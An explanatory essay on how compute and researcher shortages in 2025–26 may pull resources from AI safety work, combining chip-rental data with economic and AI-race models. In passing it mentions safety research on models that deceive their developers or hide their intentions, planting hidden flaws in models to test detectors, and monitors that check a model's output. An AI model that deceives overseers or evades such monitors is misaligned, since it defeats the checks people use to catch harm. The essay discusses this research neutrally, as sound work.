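# How shortages of compute and talent draw investment away from AI safety work

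## Scarce compute, scarce researchers and what counts as safety work

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and monitoring (watching it in use). Much of this research happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, where it needs the same computing power and skilled researchers as their other work. Both were scarce in 2025 and 2026. Companies therefore had to divide chips between serving customers and safety tests, such as testing models for deception, and divide researchers' time between speeding up training and studying how it goes wrong. It is unclear whether safety research ends up with less as a result,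 because the commercial success that makes chips scarce also pays for more of them.

### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the industry's word for computing power. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, above all the graphics processing units, or GPUs, that the American company Nvidia designs. Nvidia's H100, on the market since 2022, is the common unit of comparison. The H200 belongs to the same generation, and the newer Blackwell generation includes the B200, B300 and GB300. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, after roughly quadrupling its computing power in each of the two previous years.

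AI companies use their compute mainly for capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability research makes systems more able, and includes both the long training runs that produce new models and the many smaller experiments behind them. Serving customers, which engineers call external inference, means running finished models to answer users' requests. Published estimates rarely use these categories. Epoch AI divides compute into research, training and inference, so its estimates don't separate safety research from other research.

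Chips can move between the three uses, though some suit one job better than another. Elon Musk's company SpaceX, for example, runs both the Grok chatbot and a very large data centre called Colossus 2. In December 2026, Musk asked other firms to rent him chips for answering Grok's users so that he could "focus all unrented Colossus 2 on training", IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reported.

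### Why supply responds slowly

The supply of compute is growing fast, but it responds slowly to unexpected demand. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* quotes Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as saying that a new data centre takes a year or two. Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year, therefore had to guess its future revenue when choosing its capacity for 2027. A company that guesses too low cannot make up the shortfall in a few months.

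Memory chips are one bottleneck. The Korean manufacturer SK Hynix has ordered $8 billion of new production equipment, but Alderson, in *What next for the compute crunch*, expects it to take another couple of years to come into use. High memory prices also keep GPUs off the market. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their year-earlier level in early 2026; server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some data-centre operators delayed or dropped their plans. The shortage had not ended by November, when Tom's Hardware's *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* reported that suppliers were raising prices months after customers had signed.

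Electricity is also scarce. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in October 2025 that he might have chips in stock that he could not plug in. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* includes this remark alongside similar ones from other executives. In April 2026, the head of the cloud company Vultr said that buyers had already taken all the power available through 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story.

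AI companies sign contracts for large blocks of chips that last four or five years, and SemiAnalysis found them renewing even their old H100 leases, which kept those chips off the market. Cloud providers began to demand multi-year commitments from smaller customers, with as much as 30 percent paid in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, another Journal story, from October 2026. It mentions a start-up that needed 120 GPUs for two months and could find no suitable contract. A university group or small non-profit planning a safety experiment of that size would have faced the same market, usually with less money.

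### The shortage of 2025–26

H100 rents rose, although chip rents normally fall as better chips arrive and, until late 2025, most people in the trade expected a steep drop once Blackwell chips became common. The figures below come from two trackers. SemiAnalysis surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers about contracts, but it also helps to arrange rentals, so it has a commercial interest in the market. Ornn tracks hourly prices. Its data appear in the April Hindustan Times story, in 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which relays a summary by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

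| Chip and kind of rental | Period | Price per chip-hour, or change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Blackwell, hourly | February to April 2026 | $2.75 to $4.08 | Hindustan Times |
| B200 (Blackwell), hourly | September 2026 | $6.75 | 정 |
| H100, hourly | August to September 2026 | $2.69 to $3.28 | 정 |
| H100, H200 and B200 | January to October 2026 | up 35%, 160% and 120% | Asianet Newsable |

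A jump in use drove up the rents, and much of it came from "agents", AI programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision. According to the Hindustan Times story, traffic through the channel that OpenAI sells mainly to businesses rose from six billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free chips. Anthropic suffered repeated outages and in March limited how much its customers could use on weekday mornings, Pacific time.

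Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) is the most careful public estimate of how far demand had outrun supply. Epoch calculated how quickly Nvidia's newest chips could run a large open model, Kimi K2.6, and corrected the result against 111 real test runs. It estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second. The range is wide because long requests, such as those agents make, take far more computation per output token. Epoch also estimated that demand would be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple.

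On those figures, there was no general shortage at the end of 2025, only a possible one for long requests. The case for a shortage rests on growth rates. Epoch AI estimated that demand, at a fixed price and model size, was growing about tenfold a year, and supply 3.4-fold. If the two start level, demand a year later is nearly three times supply, and higher prices or rationing must close the gap. The tenfold estimate is weak because it relies on token totals from Google and an industry newsletter that do not separate large models from small ones. The supply estimate may also be too low, since Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year because each chip was producing more. That is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

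Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during the year. The price firms actually paid per token fell 41 percent between March and September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Better use of each chip helps explain the difference, since tokens can get cheaper while chips get more expensive if each chip yields more tokens. The same can happen if buyers switch to smaller models. Safety researchers who test a finished model by sending it questions pay by the token, while those who train or take apart their own models pay by the chip-hour.

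The newest evidence points to some easing of the compute shortage. Late in November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Chinese-language account of that report, says one executive had seen some multi-year rents fall by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, and that 59 percent of those at a trading event for GPU contracts were sellers and 23 percent were buyers. AI companies that had rented too much compute were reselling it. SemiAnalysis, which has a broader sample, measured a fall of only 10 percent in November for contracts on B300s and GB300s. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* relays a finding that the main price indexes had stayed fairly steady, which would suggest misallocated chips more than a lack of demand.

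Musk said in the IBTimes UK report that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising for large blocks with fast connections between them. He rents out a lot of compute, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, small experiments became easier to afford at the end of 2026, but work on the largest models did not. Either way, a 10% fall reverses little of the earlier rise, which had more than doubled the rent of a B200.

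### Why researchers are scarce too

Training an experienced AI researcher takes longer than building a data centre. A doctorate takes around five years, and the experience AI companies value most, running experiments on very large models, is hard to get outside the few organisations with enough chips. A shortage of compute therefore also slows the training of researchers. Higher pay draws people from neighbouring fields or other employers well before it increases the total number of trained researchers. In 2024, for example, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left to found a company.

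Shazeer's case also shows how much compute and researchers depend on each other. According to the October story in the Hindustan Times, less than two years after his return he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. A safety team with the money to hire can likewise struggle to keep researchers if it lacks the compute for their experiments.

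### Opportunity cost and shadow price

Suppose a baker has one oven, which is in use all day. An hour of baking bread earns her $60 after ingredients, an hour of cakes earns $40, and she could sell more of both. An hour spent on cakes has an opportunity cost of $60, the value of the best alternative use. An extra hour of oven time would also be worth $60 to her, because she would use it to bake bread. This is the oven's shadow price, and it applies even though she owns the oven and pays nobody by the hour. If a neighbour offers her as much oven time as she likes at $25 an hour, the shadow price drops to $25, because she can replace any hour she uses for that much.

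Compute works the same way. While a company can rent more chips at the going rate, an hour of chip time spent on a safety experiment costs it roughly the rent. When there are no more chips to rent, the company gives up whatever else it would have done with that hour, which may be worth far more. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found chips of every type sold out for short-term hire, so the listed rents understated what an hour was worth to a company that could not get one. That spring Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke of "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute". A shortage may therefore increase what a company gives up to support its safety team, even if the team runs no more experiments than before.

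AI companies may also give up compute. Sen writes in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic reportedly chose not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. If that is right, those chips were no longer worth their rent to Anthropic, perhaps because it had better ones coming.

### What safety research uses, and what counts as safety research

Some safety research needs a lot of compute. To test whether a method can detect a hidden flaw, researchers may train several copies of a large model with the flaw planted in them. Interpretability research on a large model involves running it many times and storing records of its internal activity. Monitoring can need the most compute, since a second model checks everything the first one produces and its workload grows with every new customer. Other safety work mainly needs people to describe how an AI system could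 cause a disaster, prove theorems, design tests, or read hundreds of transcripts to work out what a model was doing. A compute shortage directly limits the first kind of work, while the second kind suffers when rival employers hire its people away.

It is difficult to count the compute and researchers devoted to safety because much work serves both safety and capability. The standard example is training models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop this method to get systems to do what people want, and it also turned language models into products that people would pay for. Similarly, interpretability research can reveal dangerous tendencies or ordinary bugs, and a monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting files protects the public while also helping the developer sell the agent.

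A hypothetical company uses 5 percent of its research compute for work that only safety could justify, 10 percent for work that serves both safety and capability, and 85 percent for capability alone. Its safety share is 5 percent under a narrow definition and 15 percent under a broad one that includes the dual-purpose work. The choice of definition can also determine whether that share appears to rise or fall. If safety-only work shrinks to 3 percent and dual-purpose work grows to 20 percent, the safety share falls by two fifths under the narrow definition but rises by about half, to 23 percent, under the broad one. The company has an obvious reason to prefer the broad definition, and its critics have an obvious reason to prefer the narrow one.

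One could instead ask which projects the company would drop if it cared only about revenue. This question is more relevant here because dual-purpose work has commercial backing and is likely to keep its share of compute when chips are short, whereas someone has to make the case for purely protective work. But nobody outside the company can observe the answer, and people inside may disagree about it.

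### Three senses of diversion

Diversion is a loss of resources to a competing use, and "loss" can mean three things. Suppose a company has 2,000 chips and its safety team has 100 of them. The team estimates that it needs 150 to test the company's models properly. Two years later, the company has 8,000 chips and the team has 200, but the models are more capable and more widely used, and the team now estimates that it needs 450.

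| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chips | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Safety team's chips | 100 | 200 |
| Safety team's share | 5% | 2.5% |
| Chips the team needs | 150 | 450 |
| Shortfall against need | 50 | 250 |

The team has twice as much compute as before, so none has been diverted in absolute terms. But its share of the total has halved, and it is worse off relative to its need, with a shortfall five times as large. A press officer and a critic could each cite a true figure from this table and contradict each other. The figure for need is the least certain, because it depends on the team's own estimate. If the team had put its new requirement at 180 chips, there would be no shortfall, even with every other figure unchanged.

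The table also doesn't show what caused the change. Calling it diversion requires comparing the team's 200 chips with the number it would have had if customers had wanted less. It might have had 400, because nobody else was asking for them. But the company might also have had little revenue and still own 2,000 chips, with the team still at its original 100. In that case, customer demand doubled the team's compute even though it halved the team's share.

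## What economic models predict when an input becomes scarce

How much compute a safety team loses to customers, if any, depends on how the company would have divided its chips without their demand and on how much extra compute that demand pays for. Economists have several models of such choices, which give different answers, usually because they differ in a particular assumption.

### The equal-value rule

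An organisation gets the most out of a scarce resource when the last unit is worth the same in every use. Suppose the last chip serving customers brings in $3 an hour, and the last chip running safety experiments is worth $2 an hour to the company. The company gains a dollar an hour by moving a chip from safety to customers. Each further move gains a little less, because the safety team gives up its least useful experiments first and the added chips serve less and less profitable customers. Managers stop moving chips when the two values are equal. Both values measure only what the company gains, so they leave out the benefit of safety experiments to the public, which may be far larger.

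Suppose x units of compute in some use are worth w·ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm and w is the weight the company gives that use. The last unit is then worth w/x. When w/x is equal across all uses, each use's share of the compute matches its share of the total weight.

Suppose a company divides 100 units of compute in proportion to weights of 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers, so safety gets 5 percent. If customer demand doubles, the weight on customers rises to 90, the weights add up to 145, and safety's share falls to 5/145, or 3.4 percent. The company cares about safety as much as before, but the shadow price of compute has risen from 1 to 1.45, so it drops the safety experiments whose value per unit of compute lies between those two figures.

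| | Total compute | Safety's share | Safety's compute | Value of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5% | 5 | 1.00 |
| Customer weight doubles | 100 | 3.4% | 3.4 | 1.45 |
| Customer weight doubles, compute grows 45% | 145 | 3.4% | 5 | 1.00 |
| Compute halves, weights unchanged | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 2.00 |

Total compute has to grow by 45 percent for safety work to keep its original 5 units. If only supply changes and falls by half, for example because a data centre opens late, safety work gets half as much compute but its share stays at 5 percent, because under this formula shares change only when relative demand changes.

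If the company could rent any amount of compute at a price of 1, it would rent the 145 units in the third row, because at that point the last unit is worth exactly its rent. Safety's share would fall, but its amount of compute would stay the same. The loss in the second row therefore comes from the combination of higher demand and fixed supply. The real market lies between these two cases. Epoch AI estimates that demand at a fixed price rises tenfold a year while supply rises 3.4-fold, which would mean a customer weight of 450 and 340 units of compute. Safety would then get 1 percent of the total, about 3.4 units, which is a third less than it started with. This calculation holds the other two weights constant for a year and relies on a weak estimate of demand, so it illustrates how a fast-growing company could give its safety team less compute, but it is not a forecast that one will.

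The safety weight may also rise with the customer weight, because monitoring has to cover every new customer and some safety work therefore becomes more valuable as sales grow. If the customer weight doubles, the safety weight would have to rise from 5 to about 7.4 for safety to keep its 5 percent share. A company might well raise the weight that much for a monitor its customers ask for, but not for research into how future models could deceive their developers.

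Higher compute prices hurt groups outside the companies more. A university group with a fixed grant, for example, can't raise more money from customers. If the price of renting compute rises by 45 percent, the group can afford 31 percent less of it.

### When returns fall at different rates

If the value of each use is logarithmic in the amount of input it gets, every use shrinks by half when the value of the last unit doubles. But real uses differ in curvature, which is how quickly the value of another unit falls as a use grows.

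A safety team may have a few tests that no manager would release a model without, and little else that the company values. Its curve is steep, so it loses little in a shortage. Another team may have a long list of projects that are all about equally useful. Its curve is nearly flat, so a small rise in the shadow price can leave many of the projects worth less than that price at once. To measure the difference, we can keep the logarithm for capability and customers and set the value of safety's last unit to either 25/x² (steep) or √(5/x) (flat). Both give safety 5 units at the start, as before.

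| Curve for safety | Safety's share after compute halves | Safety's share after the customer weight doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Steep | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| Logarithmic | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Flat | 2.6% | 2.4% |

A supply cut can therefore raise or lower safety's share. When customer demand rises and supply stays fixed, safety's share falls in every row, and curvature affects only the size of the drop.

Hardly anyone has measured these curves, and modellers choose them for convenience. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its pace at a given level of capability. Gan also assumes that half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so quadrupling the normal share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. On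 those assumptions, a safety team that loses most of its compute still learns at more than half its old rate. Gan holds safety's share fixed and allocates to customers the compute that research doesn't use. A companion paper examines how a company should divide compute between customers and research.

The logarithm also makes the first unit of any use infinitely valuable, so no use ever drops to zero. Real projects have finite value. If a team's best experiment is worth less to the company than the shadow price, the team gets nothing, and a modest rise in customer demand can take it from a small allocation to none. Speculative research is more exposed to this than routine testing because its value is uncertain and a manager can easily assign it a low value.

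### A boom that bids workers away

Researchers move between employers as well as between projects, and the equal-value rule then works through wages. The standard treatment comes from the economics of natural resources. In *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy*, Corden and Neary (1982) studied why manufacturing often declines in a country that strikes oil or gas. Economists call this pattern the Dutch disease, after the effect of natural gas on the Netherlands.

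The model economy has a booming energy sector, a manufacturing sector and a services sector. Energy and manufactured goods sell at world prices, which the country cannot influence. Services sell only at home, so their price rises when local demand does. In the simplest version, workers can move between sectors but machines cannot, and workers keep moving until the wage is the same in every sector.

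The boom raises wages in two ways. Workers in energy now produce more, so energy firms offer higher wages and draw workers out of manufacturing and services. Corden and Neary call this the resource movement effect. The boom also makes the country richer, and people spend part of the new income on services. Service prices rise, service firms hire, and wages go up again. This is the spending effect. Manufacturers lose workers through both effects because they have to match the higher wage and cannot raise their prices. Service firms lose workers through the first effect and gain them through the second, so they may end up larger or smaller than before.

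Whether safety research is more like manufacturing or services depends on who pays for it. A charity that spends $10 million a year on researchers is in the manufacturer's position. If the going salary rises from $200,000 to $260,000, it can employ 38 people instead of 50. But an AI company with fast-growing revenue may choose to spend some of it on safety, and employees who have become rich on the company's shares may give money to safety groups. This funding works like the spending effect and could outweigh the pull of higher wages. The theory alone can't establish which is larger, though economists have tested the pull of higher wages in several labour markets, including farming.

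Corden and Neary also found conditions that weaken, remove or reverse the resource movement effect. If the booming sector uses little labour, as they thought was true of Britain's North Sea oil, it draws few workers away and only the spending effect matters much. If there are unemployed workers to hire, the sector can grow without taking anyone from another sector. If the new technology saves enough labour, the booming sector may need fewer workers than before, reversing the resource movement effect. The spending effect remains in all these cases, so manufacturing still shrinks unless the labour saving is large enough to outweigh it. AI companies whose own systems take over much of their programming could conceivably need fewer workers, but only if they did not find new work for the programmers.

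The most surprising result is that the resource movement effect can make manufacturing grow when machines can move between manufacturing and services. Workers leave for the energy sector, so the other two have more machines per worker, which favours whichever sector uses more machines per worker. If that is manufacturing, the resource movement effect expands it, though the spending effect still works to shrink it. The AI equivalent would be a boom that took researchers but left compute plentiful. Safety work that runs on large experiments might then expand, while work that mainly needs people shrank. The shortage of 2025–26 hardly fits this case, since the same boom was taking both researchers and compute.

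Corden and Neary measure decline against what would have happened without the boom, so manufacturing that grows by 2 percent a year has declined if it would otherwise have grown by 4 percent. Similarly, the number of safety researchers can rise every year and still be lower than it would otherwise have been.

### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Managers can count only some results, which also makes it harder to allocate scarce attention inside an organisation. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employee who divides effort between several tasks. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills, so teachers paid for higher scores will spend more time on those skills, and may take that time from curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure. A factory worker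 on piece rates may similarly produce more but neglect the machine's upkeep.

The employee follows the equal-value rule too, with personal rewards in place of the organisation's. If an hour on either task is equally tiring, and only one of them brings a bonus, every hour that needs a bonus to motivate it goes to that task. An employer who foresees this will offer a smaller bonus. When the measurement is exact, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is

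B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are what an extra unit of the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer. The fraction comes from the employee's cost of effort and equals the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a unit of the measured task is worth 10, a unit of the unmeasured task is worth 8, and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. The best bonus is then 10 − 4 = 6. If the tasks instead help each other, so that each unit of measured work adds half a unit of unmeasured work, the best bonus is 10 + 4 = 14.

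If customers want more of what the employer can measure, so that its value doubles to 20, the best bonus rises from 6 to 16 and effort moves away from the unmeasured task. The employer has weighed this loss and accepted it, so the shift is not a mistake. At an AI company, the measured task might be raising revenue or a score on a coding test, and the unmeasured task might be preventing a disaster that probably would not have happened this year even without that work.

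Holmstrom and Milgrom describe several remedies, one of which is to pay no bonus. They prove that this is best for a home builder when nobody can measure the builder's care and a job done without any care is worthless, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work for a flat wage, which seems true of many researchers. Another remedy is to divide the work, giving the tasks that are hard to measure to one person on weak incentives and the easily measured tasks to another on strong ones. Some evidence on pay fits the theory. Electronics firms tended to use their own salespeople rather than independent agents on commission where they had trouble measuring individual sales.

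The second remedy supports having separate safety teams. Separation protects the researchers' attention, but their compute still comes from a manager who also supplies the product teams and may receive a bonus too.

### A race in which compute has a price

The analysis so far leaves out competition between companies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that race to develop a dangerous technology and buy compute to do it. Each company divides its compute between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which reduces the risk of a disaster. Jensen et al. use the model to study how changes in the price of compute affect safety.

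A company that spends Xₚ units of compute on performance and Xₛ on safety achieves

performance: p = B · Xₚ^β

safety: s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

A and B stand for how productive the company is at each kind of work. The other three letters, α, β and θ, are elasticities. One percent more safety compute raises safety by α percent, and one percent more performance compute raises performance by β percent. When performance rises by one percent and safety compute stays the same, safety falls by θ percent. A large θ means that more powerful systems are much harder to make safe. θ can also be negative, for a product such as a self-driving car that hardly anyone would buy if it were unsafe.

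In this model, a company's safety, s, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or a probability of 80 percent. In the main version, each company can cause a disaster on its own, and the probability of avoiding one altogether, σ, is the product of the companies' individual probabilities. With two companies at 80 percent, σ is 64 percent.

The race itself is a lottery in which a company's chance of winning, q, equals its performance divided by everyone's performance added together. A company with a performance of 60 against a rival's 40 wins 60 percent of the time. The winner gets a prize worth 1, provided there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each company bears a cost d. With compute at a price r per unit, a company's expected payoff is

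σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (Xₛ + Xₚ)

Jensen and colleagues find that when the companies are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. The reason becomes visible when one puts the performance equation into the safety equation:

s = (A/B^θ) · Xₛ^α · Xₚ^(−θβ)

Suppose a company multiplies both kinds of compute by the same factor c. The first power contributes c^α and the second c^(−θβ), so safety changes by a factor of c^(α−θβ). More compute therefore makes the company safer if α is larger than θβ, but less safe if α is smaller, because the extra performance then creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. When compute becomes more expensive, companies buy less of it, so c is less than 1 and the effects reverse. Safety then falls if α is larger than θβ and rises if it is smaller.

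Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and the company's compute halves while the split stays the same. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and safety is multiplied by 0.5^0.25, or 0.84. If θ is 1.5, the exponent is −0.25 and the factor is 1.19. If the company starts with four-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster, its chance of avoiding one falls from 80 percent to 77 percent when θ is 0.5, rises to 83 percent when θ is 1.5, and stays at 80 percent when θ is 1.

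The split does not in fact stay the same. Applying the equal-value rule to the payoff above gives, for two identical companies,

Xₚ/Xₛ = (β/α) · [(1 + s)/(2 + 4d) − θ]

The safer the companies already are, the larger the part of their compute that goes to performance. This dampens the effect of a price change without reversing it. It also makes safety's share of compute a misleading measure of safety, because the share can fall when the odds improve and rise when they worsen. Suppose a disaster costs as much as the prize is worth (d = 1), α = β = 0.5 as before, the odds start at 20 to 1, and the price of compute doubles. With θ = 1.5, the odds improve to about 21.8 to 1, while safety's share of compute falls from 33 to 30 percent. With θ = 0.5, the odds worsen to 17.8 to 1, while safety's share rises from 25 to 27.5 percent. In this model the share falls because the companies have less danger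 to deal with, though a falling share may also be a sign of neglect.

Jensen and colleagues tested their general claims by solving the model on a computer for a large set of values, and each claim held every time. This is decent evidence about the model but not a proof, because there could be exceptions between the values they tried.

### Cheap compute for one competitor

A government or a cloud provider could also make compute cheaper for only one company. In the model, a large enough discount can bring the probability of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero, provided that the companies lose something if a disaster happens. The favoured company gets so far ahead that its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. A small discount may make a disaster more likely, since the competition stays close and the favoured company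 has more compute to spend on performance.

This result strictly holds only if the prize is fixed. A leader that gains from better performance even when no rival is trying to catch up, as a company with paying customers surely does, has a reason to keep putting compute into performance.

Jensen and colleagues compared the effects of giving a moderate discount to different companies, so that one pays half the price the other pays. When one company is better at turning compute into performance and θ is high, helping that company is safer than helping the weaker one, because a wider lead reduces some of the competitive pressure. When θ is low, helping the leader is less safe than helping the weaker company, at least where every company can cause a disaster. Both companies are then willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap mainly pushes the one behind to cut corners. At the highest values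 of θ in their example, giving neither company a discount was safest.

In the model, giving cheap compute to the more cautious company is safer only in some cases. If the cautious company is the one that believes safety is hard to achieve, helping it is better when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the other company thinks safety is trivially easy. It may not be better if their beliefs are closer together, or if every company can cause a disaster. If the cautious company is instead the one that regards a disaster as worse, helping the less cautious company was better under many of the values that Jensen and colleagues tried. A reckless company that falls behind cuts its safety spending sharply, whereas a cautious one cuts it less, so there is some reason to keep the reckless one from falling behind.

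### What the race model leaves out

The companies in Jensen and colleagues' model use compute only for safety or performance. They have no paying customers, so the model omits the use that did most to make chips scarce in 2025 and 2026, which was serving customers. One can include customers indirectly, as outside demand that raises r, the price of compute. But the model sets the prize for winning at 1, so r is really the price of compute relative to the prize, and a commercial boom increases both. If both double, r stays the same, and the result about θ predicts no gain in safety from the higher rents. The larger prize also lowers d, the cost of a disaster relative to the prize, unless disasters have become more costly as well. A lower d gives the companies less reason to be careful.

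Compute is the only input in Jensen and colleagues' model, so there is no labour market. They defend this choice partly by arguing that companies can add physical capital more easily than labour when prices change. That is reasonable for a first model, but it rules out a case in which a company has the chips for a safety experiment and nobody to run it. Companies in the model also cannot join the race or fully leave it. Expensive compute might drive out the weaker ones, and the resulting change in the number of competitors would have further effects.

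The direction of the main result depends on the values of α, β and θ. Jensen and colleagues point to a 2022 experiment at Anthropic in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. If that carries over to compute, α and β are about equal, and more expensive compute makes the world safer only if one percent more performance makes safety more than one percent harder. Nobody knows whether it does. Making a chatbot polite may get easier as models improve, while making sure that a very capable system is not hiding its intentions may get much harder, so a single θ is unlikely to describe both.

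### More racers and fewer resources each

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects spending on safety. In the model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts more of the total towards speed, because each company has more rivals to beat.

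Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reaching AGI is a good bet for companies only while the number of them racing is below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by somebody else would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result. In its model, the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even the risk of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone.

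The effect of scarcity also depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if there are few companies, since they spend part of the extra on safety, but raises that risk if there are many. A shortage of compute would therefore delay AGI in both cases, while making it more dangerous in a market of few companies and less dangerous in a crowded one. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the direction of the effect depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, whereas in this one it depends on market structure. Both factors could matter at once, but a government deciding whether to restrict chips would need different facts to apply each model.

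The second model also suggests what might happen if companies in the first model could leave the market. If high rents pushed out small developers, the remaining ones would face less competition and each hold a larger share of the total resources. By Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account, this would be an improvement. But it wouldn't help safety groups outside the companies, which pay the same rents and would feel the effects sooner.

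Both models assume that a company falls behind if it spends more on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a weaker assumption is enough. Safety work may speed a company up, for instance by catching faults early, but racing will still reduce that work as long as the same money would have bought more speed elsewhere. The argument fails only for safety work that is as commercially useful as whatever it displaces.

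Some evidence suggests that people behave as race models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game had far lower stakes than a real company faces, and it had no comparable committees. But shortages seldom affect all companies equally, and if the same pattern holds in industry, the first company to cut its safety work would be the one that had underestimated how many chips it needed.

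## Farm labour when better-paid work appears nearby

Few public records show researchers moving between AI employers, and the boom in demand for AI is only a few years old. By contrast, censuses have counted farm workers, machines and land for more than a century. Economists have also found several natural experiments in farming, in which an outside event changed conditions in some places but not others. These experiments can be used to test part of the booming-sector model, in which higher wages elsewhere draw workers out of a sector that cannot raise its prices. They also show what employers do after the workers leave, which the model largely leaves open.

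### Workers who could leave

Rural Mexico is the main source of hired workers for farms in the United States. Charlton and Taylor (2017), in *A Declining Farm Workforce*, used a survey that recorded the work histories of 9,837 people from villages across Mexico between 1980 and 2010. The chance that one of them worked on a farm, in Mexico or the United States, fell by 0.97 percentage points a year. In a rural working-age population of 16 million, that comes to about 155,000 fewer farm workers every year. American farm wages rose over the period. Lower demand for workers should have reduced wages, so it is unlikely to explain the decline.

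Charlton and Taylor attribute the decline mainly to the growth of other jobs in Mexico, smaller families and longer schooling. In 2010, villagers in their fifties had about five years of schooling, and those in their twenties had about nine. An extra year of schooling was associated with a drop of 0.17 percentage points in the chance of doing farm work that year, and about one percentage point in the long run. The full effect takes years to appear because people tend to stay in the kind of work they did the year before.

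Higher American farm wages slowed the decline but did not stop it. They made rural Mexicans more likely to work on American farms in the short run but had no significant lasting effect. This fits earlier evidence that many migrants start on farms and later move to other jobs. Growers could also look for workers elsewhere, but Guatemala's farm workforce is only a quarter the size of Mexico's, and farming's share of employment there is shrinking too.

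The study tracks a trend without a comparison group, because these changes reached every part of rural Mexico. Schooling, industry and wages rose together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The overall decline is better established, since it appears in all five census regions.

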